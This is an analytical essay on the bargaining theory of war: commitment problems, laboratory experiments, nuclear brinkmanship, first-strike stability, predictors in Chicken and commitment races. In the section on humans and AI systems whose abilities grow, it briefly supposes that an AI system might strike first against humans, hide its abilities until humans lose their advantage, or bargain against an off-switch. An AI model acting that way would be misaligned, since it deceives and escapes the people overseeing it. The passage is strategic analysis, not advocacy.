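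B could also accept limits on its power, such as giving up a fortress or a type of weapon, before A's chance to attack has passed. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) cites work by Thomas Chadefaux showing that the commitment problem can disappear if the two sides can bargain over power itself. B may refuse because the limits would leave it exposed if A broke the agreement. An outside guarantor could help, but only if it would still be strong enough to punish B after B has grown stronger.

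B may be tempted to hide its rise instead. If A doesn't notice, B gets 1.0, compared with 0.5 from holding back openly and 0.3 from a war. If discovery leads to war, hiding is better for B whenever it has more than about a 29 per cent chance of working. A knows this, so it has reason to distrust a rival that seems to be growing slowly.

Trade may give B a reason to stay content with the existing terms, but it can also make B stronger. Dong and Huang (2026) have registered an experiment on this trade-off in *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*. They expect a medium level of integration to cause preventive wars, because it speeds up the shift in power while leaving the declining side with only weak sanctions. They expect high integration to keep the peace, because the threat of severe sanctions would restrain the rising side.

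### What happened in the laboratory

A must also be patient enough for an attack to be worthwhile. If A values a reward in the second period at δ times the same reward today, attacking is worth 0.7 + 0.8δ and peace is worth at most 1 + 0.2δ, so A attacks only if δ is above one half.

Tingley tested the effect of patience in an experiment with 72 students. In each period, one player offered a division of a prize worth 1, and the other accepted or fought. The second player's chance of winning a fight fell from 0.7 to 0.3 after the first period. A fight cost each player 0.2, and the winner took the whole prize from then on. The game had a 30 per cent chance of continuing after each period for half of the students and a 70 per cent chance for the other half. A higher chance of continuing makes future periods count for more, as greater patience would. In theory, the second player should accept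 a first offer of 0.73 in the shorter game and reject every first offer in the longer one.

Each student played all 11 others in their session and then played them all again.

| First-period offers | Rejected in the shorter game | Rejected in the longer game |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, both rounds | 53% | 58% |
| All offers, second round | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, both rounds | 31% | 53% |
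| Offers of 0.7 or more, second round | 35% | 61% |

The overall difference of five points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The effect is much clearer among generous offers, where players losing power in the longer game rejected terms that players in the shorter game usually accepted. Many fights in the shorter game resulted from low offers instead. Offers there averaged only 0.56 in the first round and 0.63 in the second, and players in both games rejected nearly every offer below one half.

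All the students knew exactly how power would shift, so the experiment shows how patience affected players who already had the forecast. It provides only weak evidence about what happens as players understand their situation better. Among generous offers, the gap between the two games grew from 19 points in the first round to 26 in the second. In a separate test, students who played the longer game after a lecture on repeated games were 9 points more likely to reject the first offer than those who played it before the lecture. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5 points less likely to 25 points more likely.

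McBride and Skaperdas found a stronger effect in a game where neither side was in decline. Their game more closely matches another cause of war that Powell describes, in which a state attacks because it would lose less by fighting one war than by deterring its enemy forever. Two equal players competed for 100 points in each round, and each had to spend 30 on arms. If both chose to split the prize, each kept 20 per round for as long as the game lasted. If either chose to fight, fighting destroyed 30 points and a random draw picked the winner. The winner then got 100 points in every later round without having to arm, and the loser got nothing more.

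| Chance of another round | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from fighting | Players who chose to fight | Pairs that stayed at peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The 72 players in this experiment fought much more often when they expected a longer future. This reverses the familiar result for repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where players cooperate more if they expect to meet again. A player who loses everything in one fight can't retaliate later, so the fear of retaliation no longer deters attacks.

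*Preventive Wars*, by Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), reports the experiment closest to the two-period example. A rising player makes an offer in each of two stages, and a declining player accepts or fights. A fight in either stage is for both prizes, even if the players have already divided the first. The declining player should therefore attack if 2p₁ − cA > 1, for any later chance of winning below one half.

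Players fought less often when the shift in power was smaller, and when the rising player could make a binding offer for the second stage. The binding offer should have prevented war altogether, but the reduction in fighting was much smaller. Players also fought less when they could send each other messages or stayed in the same pairs, so people sometimes trusted each other even though the theory doesn't allow for trust. When fighting was very expensive, preventive wars almost disappeared, provided the rising player offered as much as it could in the first stage.

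Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) compared the commitment problem with private information as causes of conflict. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict, and when power was shifting, adding private information made no significant difference. If that holds outside the laboratory, a forecast that reveals private information will do little to prevent a war between a rising and a declining side. The economist Marie Claire Villeval and co-authors found that players in a rivalry game fought most when economic prospects were worsening and least when they were improving. They attribute this partly to psychological costs and reciprocity, so gloomy forecasts may encourage conflict for reasons that the bargaining model leaves out.

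### Humans and AI systems whose abilities grow

Goldstein expects this problem to be severe between humans and AI systems, because humans would be losing power and could foresee it. He gives three reasons why AI systems would gain power. First, models become predictably more accurate as developers train them with more data and computing power, a pattern known as scaling laws, so developers who spend more can expect better models. Second, some abilities have appeared suddenly in larger models after smaller ones showed no sign of them. Third, AI systems can help build better AI systems, which could make progress faster and faster.

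These reasons imply different risks. Steady growth along a scaling law would be easy to foresee, but it might be gradual enough for bargaining to keep up. Sudden abilities are harder to foresee, but humans could have reason to attack without knowing when a jump will come, just as A in the earlier example attacked if it thought a sharp fall was more than 40 per cent likely. Rapid self-improvement looks most dangerous, since both sides could expect it and neither could compensate for it gradually.

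Humans also start from a strong position, which raises the risk of conflict if Debs is right about weak rising powers. If humans had a 95 per cent chance of winning a conflict now, the two-period condition implies that they would gain by attacking if they expected that chance to fall below 90 per cent. An AI system that understood this might strike first, or hide its abilities until humans had lost their advantage.

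The obvious compromises would also shift power. In a dispute Goldstein discusses, over whether AI systems may improve themselves, any deal that allows a little self-improvement makes the AI systems stronger in the next round of bargaining. In a dispute over an off-switch, an AI system that accepts the switch becomes weaker and must then rely on humans not to use it unfairly.

He proposes that humans limit how fast AI capabilities grow and rule out recursive self-improvement. The four-period example supports this, since B could keep the peace only when A's decline was slow. This would be hard because many competing companies and governments would have to accept the same limits.

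Conflict may also be less likely than in the basic example, for two reasons. First, humans would lose the AI systems' work if they attacked. Suppose this work is worth 0.3 to them in each period of peace. In the second period, a fight would be worth only 0.2 to them, less than the work alone, so the AI systems could keep the whole prize without being attacked. Peace would still be worth up to 1.3 + 0.3 = 1.6 to humans, compared with 1.5 for attacking at the start. Second, people who own and use AI systems may not see themselves as one side in a dispute, so humans may never jointly decide to attack.

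### Whether states would attack to stop a rival's superintelligence

A state could face the same choice if a rival were close to building superintelligence. The first country to build it might outgrow every other economy, invent new weapons or find a way to disable other countries' nuclear forces. If so, nobody could make it keep its earlier promises. Its rivals might be happy to share the benefits, but they would have no guarantee of getting any. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would therefore sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres.

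In the two-period example, if A's chance of winning is 80 per cent now but will later fall to zero, A attacks unless its losses from fighting would be at least 0.6. If its chance now is only 50 per cent, it can expect 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9 from attacking, so B could still keep the peace by giving A nine tenths of the present prize. B would gain from this because it expects to take everything later. But a government that felt sure it would soon overtake its rival might not see why it should give up so much.

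The case against expecting such a war is at least as strong. To start one, leaders would have to believe that superintelligence was near, that a rival would get it first, and that it would bring lasting dominance instead of an advantage others could soon copy. If A has an 80 per cent chance of winning now and would lose 0.1 by fighting, it attacks only if it puts the chance of such a breakthrough above about 29 per cent. If it would lose 0.4, the threshold is 50 per cent. A war between nuclear powers could easily do both sides more harm than anything they were fighting over was worth, and then no forecast of decline would make an attack worthwhile.

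An attack would also have to work. Bombing a data centre would not destroy the knowledge of the people who built the system, and the rival could rebuild in secret, more determined than before. In the two-period example, A gained from attacking only if its victory had a better than even chance of settling the future as well as the present. A country that was behind could also try something less drastic, such as stealing the rival's methods, spending more on its own research or negotiating for access.

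Sabotage is a more plausible danger than open war because it takes fewer resources and the attacker may be able to deny it. It may only delay the rival, but a delay could be useful if it gives the attacker time to catch up or negotiate. But the rival might retaliate, and a dispute over a damaged computer system could become a larger conflict that neither government had planned.

Better intelligence about a rival's AI programme could give a government a reason to wait, if it showed that a feared breakthrough was years away, or a reason to act, if it showed that a breakthrough officials had dismissed was only months away. Inspections would therefore be safest alongside an agreement that slowed the leader down or guaranteed its rivals a share, so that a government that discovered it was falling behind had an alternative to attacking.

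## Check whether uncertainty was keeping the agent cautious

A government that foresees its own decline may still keep the peace if it also foresees that a war would ruin it. Nuclear weapons make that ruin easy to foresee, so they provide the best case for the view that foresight restrains governments. But nuclear powers are also cautious because of what they don't know, such as which step in a crisis would start the war or where the other side's submarines are. Better prediction of those things could make them less cautious.

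### When both sides can see the disaster

In *Living with Nuclear Weapons* (1983), the Harvard Nuclear Study Group called this restraint the crystal ball effect. Joseph Nye, a political scientist who belonged to the group, restated the argument in *Inevitability and War* (2014). He suggests that the rulers of Austria-Hungary, Germany and Russia might have been more prudent if they had seen in 1914 that the war would destroy their empires. Many leaders then expected a short war. Austria's defeat half a century earlier had caused only 36,000 casualties, whereas the Battle of the Somme alone caused 1.3 million. With nuclear weapons, leaders can see the ruin in advance, and Nye thinks this strongly influenced both sides in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

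Leaders here foresee the damage to both sides, but they may still be wrong about who would win. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.9, B puts A's chance at 0.4, and each expects to lose 0.1 by fighting. Their estimates differ by 0.5, which is more than their combined loss of 0.2, so they can't reach a deal. Now suppose both realise that each would lose 2 by fighting, twice the value of the prize. A expects 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 from fighting, and B expects 0.6 − 2 = −1.4. Each would rather give up the whole prize than fight, although they disagree as much as before about who would win.

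A crystal ball that showed the details of a conventional war might help a leader plan it better instead of deterring him. Nye thinks Germany might well have won the First World War if Britain had stayed out, and that Britain might have stayed out if Germany had not invaded Belgium. He also thinks Germany might have won by early 1918 if its submarine campaign had not helped to bring in the United States. A Kaiser who foresaw this could have chosen peace, but he could also have gone to war, left Belgium alone and limited his submarine campaign. Nuclear weapons restrain leaders more reliably because a better plan cannot prevent ruin as long as the other side can retaliate.

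It is hard to say how much of the peace between nuclear powers this effect explains. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* argues that scholars of deterrence are too sure they know why there has never been a thermonuclear war. Leaders may never have wanted anything enough to fight over it, or they may have been lucky.

### Threatening with a risk of disaster

Clearly foreseeing a disaster makes it harder to threaten anyone with it. If both sides would rather lose the prize than fight, neither can credibly threaten to start a war over it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) proposed a way around this problem, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance".

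He later illustrated it with two climbers roped together at the edge of a crevasse, an example that History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells. If one climber threatens to jump unless the other gives in, the threat is not believable, because both would die. But a climber who moves closer to the edge raises the risk that both will slip, and whoever is less willing to bear that risk gives in. This is brinkmanship, which means pressuring an opponent by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on "the balance of nerves".

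Suppose a crisis is a ladder with ten rungs. One of them, equally likely to be any of the ten, sets off a disaster. Prevailing is worth 10 to A, disaster costs it 100, and staying put is worth 0. If A climbs one rung, it can expect

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1,

so it stays put. If A alone knows which rung is fatal, it can climb safely in nine cases out of ten, and it stays put only when the first rung is the fatal one. Its expected return rises from 0 to 9.

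This assumes that one safe step makes B give way. B might do so because it doesn't know which rung is fatal and sees a one in nine chance of disaster on the next step. If B learns that A knows which rung is fatal, B will be less frightened by A's climbing, because it can be confident that A won't step onto that rung. If both know that the seventh rung is fatal, neither will be frightened by the first six. A could then pressure B only by threatening to climb to the seventh, and B wouldn't believe the threat. So A gains most from its forecast if B has no forecast and doesn't suspect that A has one.

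A less reliable forecast can still change A's decision, because A climbs whenever the risk is below 10/110, or about 9.1 per cent. Suppose A receives a report on whether the first rung is safe, and the report is right 60 per cent of the time. A receives a "safe" report in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58 per cent of cases. In those cases the risk is 0.04/0.58, or about 7 per cent, so A climbs. The next table compares this cautious agent with a bolder one that values prevailing at 20 and would climb without any forecast.

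| How often the report is right | Cautious agent climbs | Cautious agent's risk of disaster | Bold agent climbs | Bold agent's risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| 60% | 58% | 4% | 100% | 10% |
| 80% | 74% | 2% | 74% | 2% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

If half of all agents are cautious and half are bold, then without a report they escalate in 50 per cent of crises and cause disaster in 5 per cent. With a report that is right 60 per cent of the time, they escalate in 79 per cent and cause disaster in 7 per cent. With one that is right 80 per cent of the time, they escalate in 74 per cent and cause disaster in 2 per cent. With a perfect report, they escalate in 90 per cent and never cause disaster. Someone who counted only threats and troop movements would conclude that the perfect report had made the world more dangerous.

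In a real crisis, some of the risk comes from accidents, which aren't tied to a particular rung that a forecaster could identify. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) recounts how the Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack in 1983. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the warning and reported a malfunction. Even an American leader who could predict every decision in Moscow would not have known that the system was about to fail. If each rung carried a 10 per cent risk of such an accident, a forecaster could at best confirm that figure, and A would stay put. An agent that thought knowing the enemy's intentions meant knowing the whole risk would climb when it shouldn't.

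Leo Keay argues in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that AI may give leaders a much fuller picture of the ways a crisis could develop, though it is unlikely to let them foresee what will happen. He expects this picture to help them see where escalation tends to run out of control. It could also make some steps look survivable. In Keay's simulations with language models, nuclear use usually stayed limited. A leader who had feared that any nuclear strike would end in total war might find that result encouraging, even if the simulations were wrong.

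### Why certainty can tempt an agent that dislikes risk

On the ladder, A compares average results and is indifferent to risk. Many agents will accept a lower average to avoid a chance of a very bad result. Economists represent this preference by making each extra unit worth less than the one before, for example by valuing an outcome at its square root.

Suppose such an agent has 4.5 now, and escalation would leave it with either 9 or 1, each equally likely. The average outcome, 5, is more than it has, but the average of the square roots is (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is less than the square root of 4.5, about 2.12, so the agent does not escalate. Now suppose a better forecast shows that escalation would leave it with exactly 5. The square root of 5 is about 2.24, so the agent escalates. The average outcome of escalation is 5 in both cases, so the agent's choice changes only because the forecast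 removed the uncertainty.

An agent that likes risk reacts the other way. If it values each outcome at its square and already has 5.5, staying put is worth 30.25 to it and the gamble is worth (81 + 1)/2 = 41, so it escalates. With the same forecast, it would expect a certain 5 from escalating, which is worth only 25, so it would stay put.

Dislike of risk also affects what an agent demands in a negotiation. In Fearon's account, attitudes to risk contribute to war only when a side likes gambling enough to close the bargaining range. Tarar (2022), in *Risk preferences, uncertainty, and war*, finds that smaller differences in these attitudes also matter if one side doesn't know what the other will accept. Making a demand is then a gamble, as well as war itself, and even a slight increase in either side's willingness to take risks makes war more likely.

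In the running example, the chance of war is sensitive to how much A dislikes the gamble of fighting. When only B knew its cost of fighting, which could be anything from 0 to 0.2, A valued a fight at its average return of 0.5. A took 0.65, and B fought one time in four. If A dislikes the gamble and values a fight at 0.45 instead, it does best by taking 0.625, and the chance of war falls to one in eight. If A values a fight at 0.4, it takes 0.6 and there is no war. In all three cases, there is a deal that both sides prefer to fighting.

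A forecast of who would win could remove this caution. If A learns that it is sure to win, a fight is worth a certain 0.9 to it, and its dislike of gambling no longer limits its demands. Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub have used historical data to test whether real states are more careful when the result of a war is uncertain, and a later section covers their work.

### When a first strike starts to look safe

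Nuclear powers deter each other mainly through their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an attack. They put missiles on submarines and trucks so that an enemy can't be sure of destroying them all. An attacker that misses one submarine may face as many as 200 warheads.

Suppose B has 200 launchers, and A has the same chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others.

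| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Almost zero |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

Suppose disarming B is worth 10 to A, and A would lose 100 if any launcher survived. An attack is then worthwhile only if the chance of complete success is above 91 per cent, which requires A to destroy each launcher with a probability of about 99.95 per cent. If A would lose 1,000 to retaliation, the required probability per launcher rises to about 99.995 per cent. Better tracking makes no difference to A's decision until A is close to the required probability, when a small improvement could make an attack look worthwhile.

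Strategists disagree about whether A needs to destroy everything. According to The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz held that even a small chance of a highly destructive attack getting through is enough to deter. On that view, two surviving launchers deter A about as well as 20 would. Supporters of "damage limitation", which Winter-Levy describes as long-standing US policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. A leader who agrees with them could find an attack more tempting each time tracking improves, long before it is perfect.

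Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is making arsenals harder to hide and protect. Accurate missiles threaten hardened silos, and better sensors threaten mobile launchers. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a country with a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s. Radar satellites would look for the wakes of moving submarines, lasers would detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface, and underwater drones would follow them. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any surviving missiles launched in retaliation. With more accurate missiles, the attacker could use smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might weaken leaders' moral objections.

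Pimpale's argument depends on cost. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the side building interceptors can't keep up. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the other side still pays $1 million per missile, the advantage reverses. That example assumes a hundredfold cut, but Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, which would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. He expects this because so much of aerospace work is design, testing and paperwork. But at the two launch companies he examines, research and administration account for between roughly half and two thirds of spending. Eliminating all of it would make their products two or three times cheaper, so the rest of the tenfold cut would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Pimpale gives reasons to expect savings there too,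 but they are less certain because factories still need materials and people to assemble things.

### How the other side can stay hidden

The side that hides its weapons can often respond more cheaply than the side that searches for them, and without AI as good as the searcher's. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official interviewed with Winter-Levy, says a country can cover roads with netting or build decoys that look and move like missile launchers. It can also play recordings of submarines into the sea.

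AI may also help states hide their launchers. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) describe workshops that the RAND Corporation held in 2017. One group, mostly nuclear experts, concluded that AI could enable states to track an enemy's launchers. Another group, which included a leading machine-learning researcher, disagreed because an enemy can fool most learning systems with misleading inputs. Geist developed this idea in his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). In a review of the book, Karadeniz (2025) describes Geist's "fog-of-war machines", which would combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception to keep an enemy uncertain.

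An attacker also can't test its forecast without starting the war. The table above assumed independent failures, but a single trick might hide every launcher at once. A 99 per cent success rate could then mean a 1 per cent chance that all 200 survive. Lalwani asks whether a president told that an AI system had found all of China's nuclear weapons would believe it without question, and whether he would be certain enough to attack. An inaccurate forecast that seemed certain would be far more dangerous than an accurate one that its user didn't trust, because distrust would leave the user as cautious as before.

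These arguments are strongest if the hiding side has time to respond. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster by 2030. Before the last of its new missile submarines entered service, the US Navy would face sensors far beyond anything it had planned for. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who are otherwise sceptical that AI will end nuclear deterrence, accept that very fast progress could open "windows of vulnerability". In a partial precedent, between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, but it was never good enough for a disarming strike.

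A rival would notice some breakthroughs more easily than others. It would see thousands of new satellites or sensors and could start building decoys, but it might not notice software that found its launchers in pictures the attacker already had. It would then have no reason to panic, but also no reason to move its launchers.

### When each side fears the other will strike first

Even without nuclear weapons, an advantage to striking first can make a deal impossible. Suppose that surprise raises the attacker's chance of winning by 0.15 in the running example. A's chance is then 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A wants at least 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65, and B will concede at most 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, so no division satisfies both, even though they agree on every number. Powell traced this conflict, along with two others, to the commitment problem. Here, the problem is that neither side can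 commit to not attacking first. In general, a deal is possible only if the gap between A's two chances is no larger than cA + cB.

A nuclear war would normally do so much damage to both sides that the advantage of surprise can't eliminate every settlement they would both prefer to war. A disarming strike could, because it would also spare the attacker most of that damage.

The side that fears such a strike has its own reason to attack. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether rational players could go to war because each fears that the other will attack out of fear. Suppose a side loses 100 if it is struck first, 60 if it strikes first, and nothing if there is peace. It then attacks only if it thinks the other is more than 60 per cent likely to attack. If each puts that chance at 25 per cent, both wait. Now suppose better tracking reduces A's loss from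 striking first to 20. A then attacks if it puts the chance above 20 per cent, so its estimate of 25 per cent is enough. If B knows this, it is certain that A will attack, and it also has reason to strike first, because it would lose 60 instead of 100.

Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system can be destabilising merely because other states believe it works, and that a nearly effective one might be more dangerous than one that already works. If A's system were nearly effective, it could frighten B into launching early while leaving B enough weapons to devastate A. They report that Russia, worried about its mobile missiles, reinvested in large missiles in fixed silos, which it might have to launch while an attack was still under way. Winter-Levy mentions other precautions that also make accidents more likely, such as driving launchers faster and letting lower-ranking officers order a launch.

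Horowitz expects states that doubt their second-strike forces to take more dangerous risks with AI than states that trust theirs. He thinks uncertainty about AI could make governments more careful about where they use it. The danger is greatest in what he calls hype periods, when people think a technology works better than it does. An early-warning system would have to be trained on simulated attacks, since there are hardly any real ones, and an officer who trusted it too much might not question a false alarm the way Petrov did. A reliable system could reduce the danger, because a government that could quickly recognise a false alarm would have less reason to launch before it was sure.

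## Check how the other side responds to being predicted

In most of the examples so far, B behaved the same way whether or not A could predict it. But B may act differently if it knows A is predicting it. B has a reason to resist if A backs down whenever it foresees resistance, and a reason not to attack if A hits back whenever it foresees an attack.

### Playing Chicken against a perfect predictor

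In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. The political scientist Steven Brams ranks each driver's results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 2, B gets 4 |
| A drives straight | A gets 4, B gets 2 | Both get 1 |

Suppose A can predict B's choice perfectly, and B knows this. If B decides to swerve, A will foresee it and drive straight, which leaves B with 2. If B decides to drive straight, A will foresee that and swerve, because 2 is better than 1. So B drives straight and gets 4. Brams (1983), in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, suggests that A loses out because it can foresee B's choice.

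Plus' *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis* gives the same rankings for 1962. The United States could choose a blockade or an air strike, and the Soviet Union could withdraw its missiles or keep them. If the Soviets kept the missiles and the Americans launched an air strike, the result would be nuclear war, the worst outcome for both. If American leaders could have foreseen every Soviet decision, and the Soviets had known it, the Soviets could have kept the missiles and counted on the Americans not to strike. Brams has argued elsewhere that another game fits the crisis better than Chicken.

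The rankings don't show how often the drivers crash. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a fight, and a fight would do each of them damage worth 1, so a fight is worth −0.5 to each on average. If both back down, they split the prize, and if only one does, the other takes it all.

| What A can foresee | Chance of a fight | A's average return | B's average return |
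|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and B can't predict A either | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B's choice, but B doesn't know this | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B's choice, and B knows this | 0% | 0 | 1 |

In the first two rows, B stands firm half the time, the rate at which neither side gains by changing its behaviour if nobody can predict anything. A's foresight prevents every fight. A also does well while its foresight stays secret, but once B finds out, B stands firm every time and A does worse than it would with no foresight.

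B would also stand firm against a less accurate predictor. If A's forecast is right nine times in ten and A always acts on it, B gets 0.85 on average by standing firm and 0.05 by backing down. They then fight when the forecast is wrong, which is one time in ten. A could avoid those fights by always backing down, but it wouldn't need a forecast to do that.

There are 78 different games in which two players have two choices each and can rank all four results. Brams finds that an omniscient player loses in this way in Chicken and five others. In two more, both players miss a result they would prefer. Suppose A and B each rank the results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). If B disarms, A gets 3 and B gets 4 when A leaves it alone, but A gets 4 and B gets 1 when A attacks. If B stays armed, A does best to leave it alone, and A gets 2 and B gets 3. If A predicts perfectly, it will attack whenever it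 foresees that B will disarm, so B stays armed and both do worse than if B had disarmed and A had left it alone.

### When the predictor hits back

A's foresight has the opposite effect on B if A attacks when it predicts an attack and stays peaceful when it predicts peace. In the prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of trade, each side gets 3 if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 5 and its victim 0. If A's predictions are right with probability r, B's expected payoff is 3r if it stays peaceful and r + 5(1 − r) if it attacks. B therefore does better by staying peaceful when r is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

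Brams thought it reasonable to assume that reconnaissance satellites and other intelligence let the superpowers predict each other's arms decisions. If so, mutual prediction could make restraint stable in an arms race that resembled a prisoner's dilemma. But A has to stick to its rule of rewarding restraint, even though it would get 5 by attacking a B that it knew to be peaceful. Better satellites help only if B also expects A to follow that rule.

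Brams tried to solve the Chicken problem with what he calls the theory of moves. The textbook chapter *Theory of Moves* explains that players start from an existing situation, take turns changing their choices, and look ahead to where the moves will end. Suppose both drivers are swerving, which gives each a payoff of 3. If A switches to driving straight, B can do the same. A then faces a crash and swerves, and B stops there with 4. A foresees that it would end up with 2 instead of 3, so it never makes the first move.

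This works because players in the theory receive only the payoff from the outcome where they finally stop, so they can pass through a crash unharmed. That assumption may fit a trade dispute, where governments can withdraw tariffs after a few weeks, but it doesn't fit a nuclear strike, which can't be undone. In *Game theory and omniscience*, Jordan (2023) argues against Brams that the paradox cannot be resolved in normal games, and that omniscience helps in some games and hurts in others.

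### If A can bind itself first

A can escape its weakness in Chicken by throwing its steering wheel out of the window while B is watching. B must then swerve or crash, so it swerves. Foresight now makes A bolder, because A knows in advance that B will swerve.

In the opening example, A moved first and won 0.7 of the prize because it perfectly foresaw B's response. But suppose B had already bound itself to fight if A took more than 0.51. A would foresee this equally well but take only 0.51, because it could expect just 0.5 from a fight.

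A predictor can lose even when it acts first. *Open-minded updatelessness* describes a game of Chicken in which the predictor chooses first and the other driver, Alice, sees the choice before making her own. If Alice has a firm policy of driving straight even when the predictor has already done so, the predictor foresees that driving straight would cause a crash, so it swerves. To win, the predictor has to commit to driving straight before Alice settles on her policy, and she has to learn of that commitment before she settles.

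If both drivers can predict each other, there are two results in which both forecasts are right and neither driver wants to change course. Either A drives straight and B swerves, or the reverse. Each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves, and better prediction doesn't help them choose. If both throw out their steering wheels, each expecting the other to foresee this and swerve, they crash.

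### Looking many moves ahead in the dollar auction

The economist Martin Shubik described the dollar auction in 1971. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also pays its bid and gets nothing. A bidder who has offered 95 cents and hears a bid of $1 will lose 95 cents if it stops. If it bids $1.05 and the other side stops, it will lose only 5 cents. So it bids again, and its opponent then faces the same choice.

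*International Escalation and the Dollar Auction* (O'Neill, 1986) works out what happens if both bidders look ahead to the end. Suppose each has $2.50, so nobody can top that bid, and bids go up in steps of 5 cents. A bidder gains by adding up to 95 cents to win the dollar, so one that has already bid $1.55 will go to $2.50 if challenged. Its opponent has bid less than $1.55 and would have to add at least a dollar to reach $2.50 first, so it drops out. Reaching $1.55 is therefore enough to win. By the same reasoning, a bidder that has already bid 60 cents will go to $1.55 if challenged, so reaching 60 cents is also enough.

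The first bidder therefore opens at 60 cents and the other stays silent. Let b be each side's budget and s the prize, both counted in steps of 5 cents. The best opening bid, in steps, is

((b − 1) mod (s − 1)) + 1,

where "mod" means the remainder after division. Here b is 50 and s is 20. Dividing 49 by 19 leaves 11, and adding 1 gives 12 steps, or 60 cents.

A small change in the bidders' budgets can greatly change the best opening bid. If each bidder has $2.85, the first should open at 95 cents and gains 5 cents, but if each has $2.90, the first should open at 5 cents and gains 95 cents.

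Looking ahead is therefore useful only if the bidders know each other's limits. Suppose A has $2.90 and B has $2.50, and each wrongly assumes that the other's budget equals its own. A opens at 5 cents, expecting B to drop out. B bids 60 cents, expecting A to drop out. If both stick to their assumptions and the resulting plans, A goes to $1.00, B to $1.55, A to $1.95, B to $2.50 and A to $2.90. Each time, the bidder adds at most 95 cents to its own last bid, expecting the other to stop and leave it the dollar.

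| Bidders | Number of bids | Total paid for the dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Look ahead to the end, and know that both have $2.50 | 1 | $0.60 |
| Look one step ahead, with $2.50 each | 50 | $4.95 |
| Look ahead to the end, but misjudge each other's budgets by 40 cents | 7 | $5.40 |

The last two rows aren't in O'Neill's paper but follow from the same rules. The bidders in the last row reason far more carefully than those in the second, but pay more. Each had a warning when the other didn't drop out, and could have avoided the worst losses by asking what the unexpected bid revealed.

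Real players rarely stop at 60 cents, and the dollar often sells for several times its value. Shubik advised the auctioneer to wait until "the spirits are high". According to *Bubbles are rational* (2013), an auction that starts with several bidders ends with two who won't give up. O'Neill concludes that the auction exploits some irrationality in the bidders, whereas even rational players do badly in the prisoner's dilemma. Party games are weak evidence about governments, though, since the guests may be happy to pay for the fun.

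O'Neill's solution also rules out threats and secret deals between the bidders, and assumes that spending has a known limit and that a player doesn't bid when bidding and stopping would bring the same return. *On the Rationality of Escalation* (2010) shows that without a limit, never bidding is not an equilibrium for both sides, contrary to what Shubik and O'Neill had written, because if B would always give up, A should offer 5 cents for the dollar. *The risk of divergence* (2015) adds that without a limit, rational bidders might go on forever, because each can keep expecting the other to quit at its next turn and there is no final round to prove it wrong.

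Governments in an arms race or a long war also spend money they won't get back, but they seldom know how much their rival is prepared to spend. Forecasting the rival's limit would help them more than thinking another ten moves ahead.

### Commitment races

Agents that foresee a negotiation have a reason to commit themselves before it starts. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who choose purely by expected consequences make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and give in to threats that they believe. Whoever commits first can therefore control the other, so each wants to commit as early as possible, perhaps before it has thought carefully about what to demand.

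In the running example, with p at 0.6 again, suppose A and B would normally settle on 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. If A committed first to fight unless it got 0.68, B would accept the remaining 0.32, because a fight is worth only 0.3 to it. Likewise, if B committed first to fight unless it got 0.48, A would accept the remaining 0.52. But if both commit before seeing the other's commitment, their demands add up to 1.16 and they fight.

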